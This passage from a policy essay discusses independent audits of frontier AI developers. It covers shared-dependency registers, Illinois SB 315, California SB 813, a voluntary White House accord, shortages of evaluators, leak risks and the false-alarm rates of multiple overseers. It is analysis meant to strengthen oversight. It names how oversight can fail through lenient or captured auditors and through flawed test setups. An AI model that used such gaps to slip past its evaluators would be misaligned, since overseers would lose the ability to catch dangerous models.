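A register of dependencies could help overseers find shared causes of failure, though it wouldn't remove them. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial interests. Ghanem and Al-Bander's inventories cover models, tools and hosting, and an auditor who won't disclose them can score at most 1 for technology. A register for the whole field would need both kinds of information, plus the contractors and test suites that developers share. If one had existed in July, Anthropic's discovery of the open internet connection could have led every other client of Irregular to check its own tests within days. The most sensitive entries could stay confidential, as long as someone had the job of checking the register for shared dependencies.

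### What the current rules require

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to DLA Piper (2026).

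The developer hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The audit also checks whether the developer complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. An auditor could usefully catch a developer that ignored its own framework. But if the framework leaves out a danger, the developer could pass the audit without anyone having looked for that danger.

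California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must take steps by 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", which are private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. State approval could keep out incompetent or compromised evaluators. But the digest doesn't mention any requirement for developers to hire these organisations. Organisations that all meet the same criteria may also use similar methods.

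One earlier draft of SB 813 would have presumed, in lawsuits over injuries or damage, that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model. This presumption would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier, so removing it was probably an improvement. Some drafts would also have taken effect only if another bill, AB 1405, passed, but the digest of the final version contains no such condition.

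President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the accord will have the same main problem as Gujarat, and no regulator will be able to punish a bad result.

As far as the published summaries show, none of these three measures assigns auditors at random, pays them from a common fund or repeats a sample of their audits. The Illinois audits are more than a year away, so there is time to add at least the repeat audits.

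### Scarce experts, leaks and false alarms

All of these measures require people, but Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo had 15 to 20. Random assignment achieves little if only two organisations can do the work, and splitting a good team in half may leave neither half able to do the work well.

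This is a strong objection to creating many new evaluators quickly, but a weaker one to cheaper designs such as sealed verdicts and a register, which need few extra experts. The opening table also suggests that a mediocre evaluator with separate evidence can be more useful than another excellent one that sees the same file. Governments could also train more people. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audits in nine industries and estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or US might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI.

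Every extra person with access to a model's inner workings could leak them or become a target for spies. Evaluators who work for rival developers might carry secrets from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where small, isolated teams examine confidential information on secure premises. Anthropic and the British institute have tested a way to run evaluations that keeps each side's secrets hidden from the other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

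Stein and colleagues would give the most sensitive model tests to public bodies, partly because their staff can hold security clearances. Private auditors would concentrate on company governance, security, and tests that need only ordinary access to a model. This should reduce leaks, but a single government could then restrict or weaken the most important tests. If two allied governments each kept their own testers, that risk would be smaller, though this would mean sharing more secrets. Overseers can gather some useful evidence, such as users' reports of harm, without access to a developer's secrets.

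The objection about false alarms is harder to answer, because the independence that helps overseers catch more dangerous models also makes them block more safe ones. In the earlier example, where any one of four overseers can block a release, they would block 18.5% of safe models if their errors were independent, compared with 5% if all four always objected to the same ones.

When an overseer objects to releasing a model, it would be safer to let that overseer decide whether new evidence answers its concern than to settle the objection with one further test. Suppose the test clears 80% of the safe models that reach it, but also 10% of the dangerous ones. The share of safe models blocked would fall from 18.5% to 3.7%. But about 10% of dangerous models would get through, as many as with a single overseer, because one test would decide every disputed case. Letting the objecting overseer decide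 would delay the release of more safe models, so this rule suits the few dangers that could cause a catastrophe.
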